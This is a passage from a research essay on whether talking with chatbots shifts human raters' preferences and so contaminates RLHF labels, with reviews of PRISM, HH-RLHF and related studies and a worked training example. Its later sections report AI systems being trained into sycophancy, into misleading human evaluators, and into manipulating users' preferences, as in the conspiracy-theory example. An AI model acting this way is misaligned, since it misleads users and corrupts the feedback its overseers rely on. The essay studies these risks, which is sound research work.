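Suppose 1,000 raters compare two answers about the train strike, one about timetables and one about the drivers' pay. All of them prefer the answer about pay, but each has a 20% chance of clicking the wrong button. About 800 will choose the answer about pay, so the majority choice will match the raters' preference.

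Now suppose the raters have no settled preference and favour whichever aspect of the strike they read about last. 600 choose timetables after a chat about cancelled trains, and 600 choose pay after a chat about the pay dispute. Another 10,000 raters would give a more precise estimate of what people choose after the first chat, but they would not show what people would choose without it.

Researchers can't easily distinguish noisy preferences from constructed ones by retesting people. Agreement after three days was 68%, and the other labels may have changed because of random mistakes or because people had different things on their minds at the second session. A constructed preference can also look stable if the setting is the same both times. To detect it, researchers have to change the setting and see whether the labels change too.

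Constructed preferences still carry some information. A rater who thinks about timetables because of a chat about cancellations is still weighing something that matters to many passengers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that training on such labels can be reasonable. Contamination becomes a risk when a model's own text determines which considerations come to mind, because this could push many raters toward that model's answers.

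### Annotators who ask a chatbot

A rater can also have a chatbot choose the answer, in which case the label records the chatbot's preference, whatever the rater thinks. This also moves the labels toward what a model already does, but it is not convergence, because the rater's view need not change.

In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI. One contractor said that people did it "all the time", and another admitted doing it. Two interviewees worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts ban the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. The article gives no estimate of how many contractors do this. Cox also spoke to someone who had worked for several AI companies and had sometimes chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

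The newest measured estimate of chatbot use comes from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), based on a short survey about drones run in July and August 2025. The survey recorded when people copied its questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, and asked them at the end whether they had used AI. By these signs, 8% of participants on Prolific had used a chatbot for their written answers, compared with 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older site for small paid tasks. Each figure comes from about 50 people. The Mechanical Turk figure may include some who were not working independently, because 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses.

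The task probably matters as much as the site. Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro estimated in an earlier study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, that about a third of Prolific workers used a language model to summarise scientific abstracts, which is more tedious than answering questions about drones. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had seen signs of such use in their own data. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

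All these estimates are about writing, but a preference label takes only a click. Asking a chatbot to compare two long answers could save a rater reading time, but choosing at random is quicker. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users did worse than other participants on a multiple-choice question about a passage they had just read (67% correct, against 91%), although chatbots answered it easily. Xu and Malkin think some of these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. Raters who did the same would add random errors to the preference labels, and a chatbot's opinions would appear only in the written reasons that some projects also ask for.

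## Does talking with an assistant first bias the choice between its answers?

The third claim in the chain is that people's labels shift toward what a chatbot already does. This can happen when a model suggests a label, but preference data usually comes from people who get no suggestion and simply talk with a model, then choose between two replies. To test whether the conversation biases the choice, a researcher would randomly assign raters to talk with models that frame a subject differently, then have them all judge the same pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The nearest evidence comes from datasets in which people talked and chose in the same session, and from experiments on related questions.

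### Raters who pick what they read next

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which participants wrote an opening message and rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants then had to continue with the model they scored highest for at least one more turn. On each later turn, they saw two replies from that model, which differed only because the model chooses its words partly at random. These pairs were more alike than the opening replies, and participants gave them closer scores.

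The dataset has 8,011 conversations with 27,172 exchanges, so about 19,000 exchanges came after the lock-in. More than half of the 68,371 ratings are therefore for answers from a model that the rater had already picked and read. Raters had less exposure before the opening ratings, but still some, because they held about five conversations each and 84% had used a language model before, either directly or inside another product.

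Before talking with any model, PRISM's participants also rated how important qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity were to them. After each conversation, they rated how well their chosen model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. These two later sets of ratings mostly matched each other, but neither was closely related to the first ratings. Perhaps participants formed their reasons during the conversation. But someone who values creativity in general may not need any in an answer about immigration, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that the models or the design of the task could also explain the mismatch.

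Anthropic's early dataset, HH-RLHF, had raters choose between two replies at every turn. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the replies could come from one model or from two, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In one part of the project, raters asked for help and chose the better reply. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there.

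When Anthropic identified its most prolific workers, roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. If that share held for all of the roughly 162,000 comparisons, these workers made an average of about 6,500 choices each. In the last phase, which lasted about five weeks, Anthropic retrained its models on the new labels roughly once a week and gave the workers the updated models, so some workers were probably reading text from models that their own earlier choices had helped to train.

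Bai and colleagues raise the possibility that this exposure changed workers' judgement, but they did not test it. When workers compared some of the early models again, the gaps between the models were smaller than in a previous test. The main reason was probably a change in how the models picked words, but the researchers add that workers' expectations may also have changed because they had mostly been talking with better models. That would be an effect of exposure, though it might only mean that the workers had learned what a good answer looks like.

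The reward model trained on these labels predicted workers' first choice in a conversation slightly better than their later ones, but its accuracy barely changed after that. This suggests that workers' preferences did not drift in different directions as they talked, since that should have made their choices steadily harder to predict. Their preferences could still have drifted in the same direction without lowering the accuracy, because the reward model would have learned that drift from the same labels.

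Public comparison sites expose voters to different models more evenly. On compar:IA, two models answer side by side, so a voter reads both instead of reading more and more from one favourite. But voters also bring habits from elsewhere, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day might prefer an anonymous answer that sounds like ChatGPT without noticing the resemblance. According to Termignon and colleagues, the site requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers. This makes it hard to check whether people's votes change between visits.

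### When could exposure tip a choice?

Reward models usually turn the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that a rater will choose one of them. The same formula can show where exposure would matter:

**chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)**

**Δ = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (fit of A − fit of B)**

Here "quality" is how good an answer would seem to the rater without the conversation, "fit" is how closely it matches the words or framing they have picked up, and *b* is the strength of the effect. Nobody has measured *b* for chatbot conversations.

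If both answers fit equally well, exposure does not bias the choice between them, however large *b* is. A rater who has picked up the term "industrial action" cannot favour one reply for using it when both do. This limits the possible bias in PRISM's later turns, where both replies came from the same model. The bias can be larger when a familiar model's answer is compared with an unfamiliar model's, or when only one of a model's two replies repeats its usual framing.

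Exposure also matters most when the choice is close. Suppose it adds 0.2 to Δ in favour of A. If the answers are equally good, the chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 55%. If that chance was already 88%, it rises only to 90%.

We might expect *b* to be above zero because people often come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly (the *mere exposure effect*) and tend to respond well to text that is easy to read. Familiar terms also seem to help listeners. In the eye-tracking study, listeners were slower to find an object when their partner dropped the name the two had been using. A reply that switches from "industrial action" to "walkout" may therefore take slightly more effort to read. But that study tested how people understand a partner, not how they choose between answers. Familiarity might also make an answer less appealing, since people can tire of a chatbot's favourite phrases.

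### Choices before and after a conversation

PRISM-X, the follow-up to PRISM, recorded people's choices before and after they talked with the models. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues had the 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, compare four anonymous models. The first was a generic Llama model from Meta. The second was the same model after training on the pooled PRISM ratings. The third had also learned a separate set of values for each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions.

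Each participant went through the procedure four times, once each on a subject of their choice, a question about their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote one message, read a reply from each of four models and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four models side by side for at least two minutes and ranked them.

| Model | Share of first choices | Odds of first choice | Odds of top rank after talking |
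|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual ratings | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Given a description | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The odds compare each model with the generic one. The models ranked in the same order before and after the conversations. The trained models' lead grew slightly, but the margins of error overlap. So talking with the models did not reverse people's first impressions, at least overall.

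These totals do not show how many individuals changed their favourite, and some apparent changes would be noise anyway. Even when participants ranked and rated the models at the end of the same conversations, the model they ranked first was also the one they rated highest only 68.8% of the time. The stable order does not rule out convergence, because it would also have stayed the same if talking had made people more attached to the model they picked at the start. All participants talked with all four models, so there was no group without a conversation for comparison.

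To find out what people were rewarding, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' text from 1 to 10 on several traits. The next table shows how much one extra point multiplied a model's odds of being the favourite, with the length of its text held constant:

| Trait | After one reply | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, detailed content | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| Sycophancy | 1.10 | 1.18 |
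| Relationship-seeking | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.12 |

An odds ratio of 1.18 means that a model with a 25% chance of coming first would have about a 28% chance if it were one point more sycophantic. Models got about the same advantage (1.19) from appearing in the rightmost of the four panels, a position unrelated to their quality.

Sycophancy was a stronger predictor after the conversation than before it. This may be because people grow fonder of flattery as they talk, but they also had more flattery to respond to by then. An opening message gives a model little to agree with, and the later scores covered the whole conversation, in which the models had more chances to flatter.

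Training on the PRISM ratings strengthened all three traits. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two models on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher on specificity. They were also slightly less willing to take a clear position, and wrote about 300 more characters per conversation. Each extra 100 characters in the first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once the researchers accounted for length, the model trained on pooled ratings was not clearly preferred after one reply (1.02), but it was after the conversation (1.19).

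PRISM-X also contains a small sign that raters converge with the model. In conversations with at least three user messages, each extra point of sycophancy in a reply predicted a rise of 0.057 points in how much the participant's next message praised or agreed with the model. The influence of users on models was stronger, at 0.151 points. Participants hardly ever flattered the models, though, and 90% of participants got the lowest score. The study does not report whether the people who became more agreeable also ranked the model higher.

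When a technical failure kept one model from producing its first reply, participants rated their conversations with the working models 1.69 points higher out of 100. Their ratings of one model therefore depended partly on what they had just seen from another, although comparing a model with an error message is very different from absorbing a chatbot's framing.

Comparing the two studies offers some evidence about longer exposure. Between them, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when shown the descriptions of an ideal AI model they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This suggests that two years of growing use had not changed their general wishes much. However, people may readily agree with their own earlier words, as the experiments on choice blindness suggest, and a wish for honesty or politeness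 is too general to reveal a shift in framing.

The share of participants who wanted personalised guidance did rise significantly, from 42.2% to 49.8%. Chatbots increasingly offered this over the same period, so people may have come to want what they were getting. They may also simply have found it useful.

### Are people polite to the system they are rating?

Raters could also favour a chatbot out of politeness. Reeves and Nass (1996) reported that people evaluated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the evaluation than when a different computer did. They compared this to telling an author on the phone that you liked their book.

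In a version that Nass, Moon and Carney published in 1999, people completed a tutoring session on a computer, then evaluated the computer's performance on the same machine, on a different computer in another room or on paper. People who used the same machine gave more positive evaluations. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, which recounts the experiment, participants denied in interviews afterwards that they had been polite to a computer.

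A chatbot that asks for a thumbs-up in its own window is in much the same position as the computer that asked about itself. But later studies cast doubt on how far people treat machines as they treat each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred more to an interviewer, and tried harder to please it, when it was supposedly human than when it was a computer. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the 1994 study behind the theory that people treat computers as social beings, and found that people no longer treat desktop computers this way. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of considerate behaviour for robots, and found that people were not considerate to robots in the same way as to humans.

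Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for emerging technology. Chatbots were new when people rated them for PRISM in 2023, and they talk much more like a person than a desktop computer does. Many people now use them daily, so any politeness might be fading. None of these experiments tested a chatbot built on a language model.

If people are polite to chatbots, their politeness could raise thumbs-up rates and slider scores. It should have little effect on a choice between two replies from the same chatbot, because the rater has to reject one of them anyway.

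### Other reasons to favour a familiar model

Suppose a dataset did show that raters increasingly favour the models they have been talking with. Convergence would be only one possible reason.

PRISM gave each person more text from whichever model they had scored highest, so people may have rated that model well later because they liked it from the start. For example, someone who enjoys brisk answers would go on to read more of them and rate them well.

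The lock-in could also hide a real increase in liking. Suppose one rater scores four equally good models, and the scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 10 points above the average by luck. When the winning model answers again, its score will probably drop by about 10 points, even if the rater likes it just as much as before. If the conversation had made the rater like the model 5 points more, the score would still fall by about 5 points.

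Raters may also have learned something true about the models from the conversation. After several turns, a programmer may notice that one model's code usually runs and another's often fails, and it is then good judgement to prefer the first model's next answer.

People may also value consistency within a conversation. A user who has spent four turns planning a holiday by train will probably prefer a fifth answer that keeps to the plan and uses the same terms. This preference is reasonable, and it would bias training only if the reward model learned to favour that plan or those terms for people who had never discussed them.

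Finally, the model may have adapted to the rater. Chatbots reuse their users' words, and people seem to like being copied. Branigan and colleagues describe research in which people gave better ratings to a partner who mimicked their posture and movements, even when they did not notice the mimicry. A rater's taste could therefore stay the same while the replies came to suit it better, and the labels would then reward mirroring.

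Raters could click the same answer whether they had been misled, had become better informed or had simply been flattered, so a reward model trained only on the clicks and the text could learn the same preference in each case.

### When is an influenced label a worse one?

A label can be good even if the rater would have chosen differently without the conversation. Its quality could also depend on whether the rater endorses it on reflection or, where the truth is known, whether it is accurate. These standards often agree but can conflict.

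Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their father had a "heart attack". He collapsed and stopped breathing, and paramedics restarted his heart with a defibrillator. The chatbot explains that this was a *cardiac arrest*, in which the heart stops pumping blood, whereas a heart attack happens when a blockage cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. The user adopts the new term and asks what to do if it happens again. They get two replies, one explaining CPR and how to find a defibrillator, and the other explaining how to recognise chest pain.

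Before the conversation, the user might have chosen the reply about chest pain, so the label has changed. But the reply about CPR is more useful when someone has stopped breathing, and the user would almost certainly stand by choosing it. Treating the original choice as correct would count an improvement as damage, so the definition of contamination excludes differences that reflect better information.

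The same term could also make the label worse. If the father had chest pain but stayed conscious, and the chatbot wrongly called this a cardiac arrest, the user might choose the reply about CPR, which is for a different emergency. If a doctor pointed out the mistake, the user would probably want to change the label.

People can also choose poor answers for reasons other than this influence. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. A label from a rater with no exposure shows what that person would have preferred without the influence, but the preferred answer may still be poor.

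Checking replies for accuracy helps less when the chatbot has framed a political question. Suppose a user asks whether the state should tax inheritances, and the chatbot calls this a "death tax" and talks about families who have to sell their farms. The user then picks a reply about protecting farms over one about inequality. Both replies are accurate. If the user learned nothing new from the conversation but would have picked the reply about inequality before it, the conversation has biased the preference label.

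The user probably did learn something, perhaps that the tax could force a family to sell a farm. But they did not hear an equally relevant fact about how unequal inheritances are. They are better informed about one side of the question, so it is unclear whether their judgement has improved.

Asking the user to reflect could help, but only if they also consider what the conversation left out. Someone who has just been reading about farms may defend their choice by talking about farms. In the experiments on choice blindness, people even gave reasons for choices they had not made. A more demanding approach would be to explain the argument about inequality to the user, use a neutral name for the tax and then ask them to choose again. If they still preferred the reply about farms, the chatbot would have influenced the label without making it worse by the user's own standards.

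That may be enough for a single user, but it is less reassuring for a dataset, because thousands of raters may have talked about farms with the same model. Even if each rater sincerely stands by their choice, their combined labels could give too little weight to a concern that many would have raised on their own.

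## What does training do with a small shift in the labels?

Nobody has measured how much talking with a chatbot shifts people's choices between its answers. But the mathematics of RLHF shows what training would do with a shift of a given size, and studies of other biases in preference labels give some idea of how closely real training matches the mathematics.

### One score for quality and familiarity

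Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a method from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. The formula in the previous section comes from this model, in which the chance of choosing an answer is the *logistic function* of the difference between the two answers' scores.

With r for an answer's quality, s for how far it uses the framing that the rater has adopted (from 0 to 1), and L for the strength of the pull toward that framing (previously *b*), the difference that decides the choice is:

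**(r₁ − r₂) + L(s₁ − s₂) = (r₁ + Ls₁) − (r₂ + Ls₂)**

The right-hand side is the difference between two scores, each equal to r + Ls. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly will learn this sum, and we can't tell how much of it is quality by collecting more labels. Suppose raters choose an answer that uses "industrial action" over one that uses "walkout" 60% of the time. The reward model would learn the same scores whether the first answer was better or the raters only preferred the familiar term.

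*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who learn by trial and error. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and an observer records only the choices. A user with a fixed bias misperceives some outcomes, and so behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options have different success rates. For example, someone who overlooks a quarter of all successes treats an option that succeeds 80% of the time as an unbiased user would treat one that succeeds 60% of the time. The observer can therefore do no better than guess which kind of user made the choices.

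An observer who can interfere may learn more than one who only watches. If the observer makes an option fail every time, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues show that this test works for confirmation bias but can fail for a fixed bias. With preference labels, the equivalent test would be to change what raters read before they choose.

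The extra term is zero when both answers use the framing equally, so a reward model can learn to prefer the framing only from pairs in which one answer uses it more than the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same point about answers to a mistaken user. A reward model can learn to favour agreement only from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. But once the reward model has learned such a preference, it applies it to every answer it scores.

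### A worked example

Suppose a policy can frame a train strike in two ways. Framing A emphasises the disruption to passengers, and framing B emphasises the pay dispute. The two are equally good, so raters with no exposure would choose each half the time. The policy happens to use A in 60% of its answers. Raters who have been talking with it choose A in 60% of mixed pairs, which is a separate assumption that happens to have the same number. To predict those choices, the reward model has to score A higher by:

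**ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41**

The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to earn more reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues give the formula for the best possible trade-off. With two framings, it comes to:

**new odds of A = starting odds of A × e^(reward gap / penalty strength)**

The odds of A are the share of answers that use A divided by the share that use B, so they start at 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. With a penalty strength of 1, they rise to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the policy uses A in 69% of its answers. With a penalty strength of 0.1, they rise to about 86, and A's share is about 99%. With labels from raters who had no exposure, both framings would have received the same reward, and A's share would have stayed at 60%.

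The developer may repeat the process with the new model as the starting point. The next table shows A's share over three rounds at a penalty strength of 1:

| Raters' choices in mixed pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A 60% of the time | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| A as often as the latest model uses it | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

The pull stays constant in the first row and grows in the second as raters read more answers that use A. Mixed pairs become rarer as A's share approaches 100%. If the policy writes the two answers independently, 48% of pairs are mixed when A's share is 60%, but only about 2% are when it is 99%. With so few mixed pairs, few labels could show it if raters later came to prefer B.

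The example depends on these assumptions:

- The Bradley–Terry formula describes how raters choose, and the pull is the same for all raters and prompts.
- The answers differ only in framing, and the raters have learned nothing that would justify preferring A.
- The developer has unlimited labels, and the reward model fits them exactly.
- Training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty.
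- Nothing else in training, such as automatic checks or labels from AI models, affects the framing.
- In each new round, the labels come from raters who have been talking with the latest model, and the penalty applies to moving away from that model.

Changing some of these assumptions makes the effect much smaller. If the penalty were always based on distance from the original model, A's share in the first row would stay at 69% however many rounds followed. The shift would cancel out if half the raters had been talking with a model that favoured A and the other half with one that favoured B equally strongly.

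Many raters may have little exposure to the model, which would dilute the shift in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use similar mathematics to ask what would happen if stressful working conditions changed raters' preferences. They have no direct evidence that this happens, and their numbers are only illustrative, but their method of accounting for dilution also applies here. If only a fifth of the raters had been talking with the model, raters overall would choose A 52% of the time instead of 60%. A's share would then rise to 62% at a penalty strength of 1 and to 77% at 0.1.

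Shapira and colleagues show that training changes a behaviour most when the starting model varies a lot in whether it behaves that way, and hardly at all when it almost always or almost never does. If the policy started out using A in only 1% of its answers, the same reward gap would raise this to just 1.5% at a penalty strength of 1.

A small pull can still reverse the direction of training. Suppose B is slightly better, so raters with no exposure would choose A only 45% of the time. At a penalty strength of 1, training on their labels would lower A's share from 60% to 55%. With the same pull as before, exposed raters would choose A 55% of the time, and training on their labels would raise A's share from 60% to 65%.

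### Random errors and shared leanings

Wrong labels are common in preference data, and reward models can tolerate many of them if they are random. Wu, whose experiment showed how rarely raters report a swapped answer, also trained reward models on about 161,000 of Anthropic's comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. Wu then measured how much higher the models scored the preferred answer than the rejected one on test pairs with their original labels. This margin halved for a small reward model when 16% of the training labels were wrong, and for a larger one when 33% were wrong.

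Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model scored the preferred answer higher, was a poor warning sign of reversed labels. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

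Reversing labels at random weakens a preference but can't create one. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, reversing a tenth of the labels at random lowers that answer's share to 66%. If raters are evenly split, the labels stay evenly split. In the worked example, exposure also changes ten of every hundred labels on mixed pairs, but all ten change from B to A. Wu's result that reward models can tolerate many random errors is therefore no reason to expect them to tolerate contamination.

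Contamination could even make a reward model look more accurate. If raters split evenly between two equally good framings, A and B, no reward model can be expected to predict their choices correctly more than half the time. If exposed raters choose A 60% of the time, a reward model that always favours A will predict their choices correctly 60% of the time, as long as the test labels also come from exposed raters.

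Wu found that it also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels where the choice was closest nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% where it was clearest left the signal largely intact. Close choices are also the ones exposure is most likely to change. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, which is a much larger change than moving raters from 50% to 60%.

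Hiring more raters may also add less information than it would if their labels were independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters split into groups of 200, where each group works under the same conditions. If the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1, the labels from all 1,000 are only about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF, but raters who have all been talking with the same model might give correlated labels.

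### Can a reward model exaggerate a leaning?

In the worked example, the reward model learns exactly the leaning in the labels. Real reward models can exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found this in a study of length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The study first examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train four public reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters had preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had preferred it 54.4% of the time.

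The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one of the five features while changing as little else as possible. People were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model was clearly more likely to score it higher (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' rankings differed from the majority human choice more than half the time.

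Of the five features, jargon is the closest to vocabulary picked up from a chatbot. Raters may have had a good reason to prefer answers with jargon, such as their greater detail, but the reward models seem to have learned to reward the jargon itself. They could learn to reward a familiar framing in the same way, even if exposed raters favoured it only slightly. But they didn't exaggerate every preference. They scored sycophantic answers higher about as often as people preferred them, and their scores mostly matched people's preferences about list formatting.

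Further training reduced the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. In the examples used for this training, the answer with the added feature always lost. To correct a bias this way, a developer has to know which feature to target. A fondness for lists may be easy to spot, but a framing that most raters now share may not look like a bias.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a model's answers then shift toward those the reward model scores higher. They used factual questions to which the user suggested a wrong answer, or doubted the answer the model had given. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On about 30 to 40% of the prompts, public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average.

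The researchers then had a model write several new answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The reward gap therefore predicted the direction of the change, as in the worked example. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that training on the PRISM ratings strengthened sycophancy, which participants then rewarded again.

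Picking the highest-scoring answer can amplify the effect of even a tiny reward gap. If the answers in the worked example differed only in framing, the best of four would use framing A 97% of the time, however small its advantage. Real answers also differ in quality, and those differences would often outweigh a small preference for one framing.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because a rater who shares the user's mistake tends to prefer answers that agree with it.

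### Higher approval without better answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that RLHF can teach a model to win approval without improving its answers. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten minutes to judge a program. Depending on the set-up, RLHF increased the share of outputs that people judged correct by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were actually correct barely changed. People also became worse at spotting errors. They accepted 48% of wrong programs written after RLHF, compared with 30% before.

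*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found major bugs in the code behind these findings that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. The reviewers corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people. The GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew although early users had seemed to like it, is better evidence that approval and quality can diverge.

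Contamination could raise approval in the same way, without the model misleading anyone about the facts. If exposed raters compared the worked example's original model with the version that uses framing A 99% of the time, they would prefer the new version about 54% of the time, even though its answers would be no better.

### When a model can change what people want

In the worked example, conversations happen to shift the raters' preferences, and training then exploits the shift. Training can also reward a model for causing the shift. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a version of the usual mathematics in which a person's preferences can change, including through the AI system's influence.

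One of their examples is a user called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if the system showed him one. The first conspiracy theory loses the system 100 points, because Bob still dislikes it. Each later one gains 100 points, because Bob now believes in them. The system's total score is positive by the third step, so training it to maximise the sum of Bob's approval at each step would teach it to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

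A developer could instead score everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer collected his feedback, the system would keep encouraging those beliefs even if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Collecting new feedback might not help, because Bob would probably ask for more of the same. A similar problem would arise if raters had already adopted a chatbot's framing when a developer first collected their labels.

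Rewarding a system only for its next action doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click immediately and damages the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for a system that can influence people's preferences. Each goal either allowed unwanted influence or risked restricting the system too much, in some cases so much that it could do nothing.

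Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to scoring a system by the person's final preferences, since raters judge an answer after reading it. This rewards anything in the answer that persuades them, including flattery. But when a developer trains on separate answers, an answer isn't rewarded for making the rater like the next one. Training on ratings of whole conversations could reward that influence, because a model that got users to adopt its framing early might receive better ratings at the end.

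This theory does not determine which kinds of influence are bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. They measure influence by comparing a person's preferences with how those preferences would have developed without the system. The definition of contamination uses a similar comparison but excludes changes that reflect better information, which cannot be identified from the mathematics alone.

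### Loops between models and users

Over several generations of models, people and models could reinforce each other's views. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could eventually make a whole population confident in a false belief. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from the opinion of a shared AI system. The system bases its opinion on theirs, but people treat it as an independent source. Each person therefore counts their earlier opinion again as if it were new evidence.

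Whether the group goes wrong depends on a single product:

**number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI**

A trust of 1 means giving another opinion as much weight as one's own. If the product is above 1, the group becomes more and more confident in a wrong answer. Otherwise, it approaches the right one. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction puts the product above 1. But people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large group won't necessarily go wrong.

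The worked example has a similar threshold. Suppose raters choose A as often as the latest model uses it, and the penalty is always for moving away from the original model. A's share then keeps rising toward 100% at a penalty strength of 1, but levels off at 69% at a strength of 2. A loop between raters and a model can therefore amplify a preference without pushing it all the way to 100%.

Qiu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people discussing four questions from Reddit with an authority. The same model played the authority, which based its opinions on the simulated people's views. On all four questions, those views converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and the simulation gave them no new evidence about the questions.

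Evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' WildChat messages over about a year. The trend turned downward at each of three dates when the site switched to a new version of a GPT model. But over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety suggested a decline after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

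The researchers call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. A new version may be better at some tasks, so people may use it for different things and write about different subjects. The drops also don't show that the new versions had learned anything from these users' earlier conversations.

Some things work against a loop. Qiu and colleagues mention that people check facts and that models gain some abilities from sources other than human opinion. Feedback may also push models in different directions. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates users who tend to choose models that fit their politics, and finds that their feedback can make the models diverge. If each company trains on ratings from its own users, opposite shifts at two companies would not cancel out, because neither company's data would contain both.

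Personalisation could create many small feedback loops instead of one large one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a person with an assistant that closely follows their preferences. In the model, this close match builds trust, so the person uses the assistant more, and its influence then keeps their preferences close to those it learned earlier.

People can also bring in ideas that a model would not have supplied. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which groups repeatedly revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Real users and raters may therefore slow the feedback loop, in which case simulations with only AI participants would exaggerate it.

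## How does user convergence distort the measurement of sycophancy?

Developers can test a model for sycophancy to check whether training has made it too agreeable. Most tests count agreement with the user as sycophantic when the facts don't support it. But a real user and the model may agree because the user has adopted the model's view.

### Tests with scripted users

Many sycophancy tests use a script in place of a person. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write multiple-choice questions in which an imaginary user reveals a view on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is how often the tested model's answer matches that view. With two options, a model that ignored the user would match about half the time.

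Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, extended this to more realistic requests. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways:

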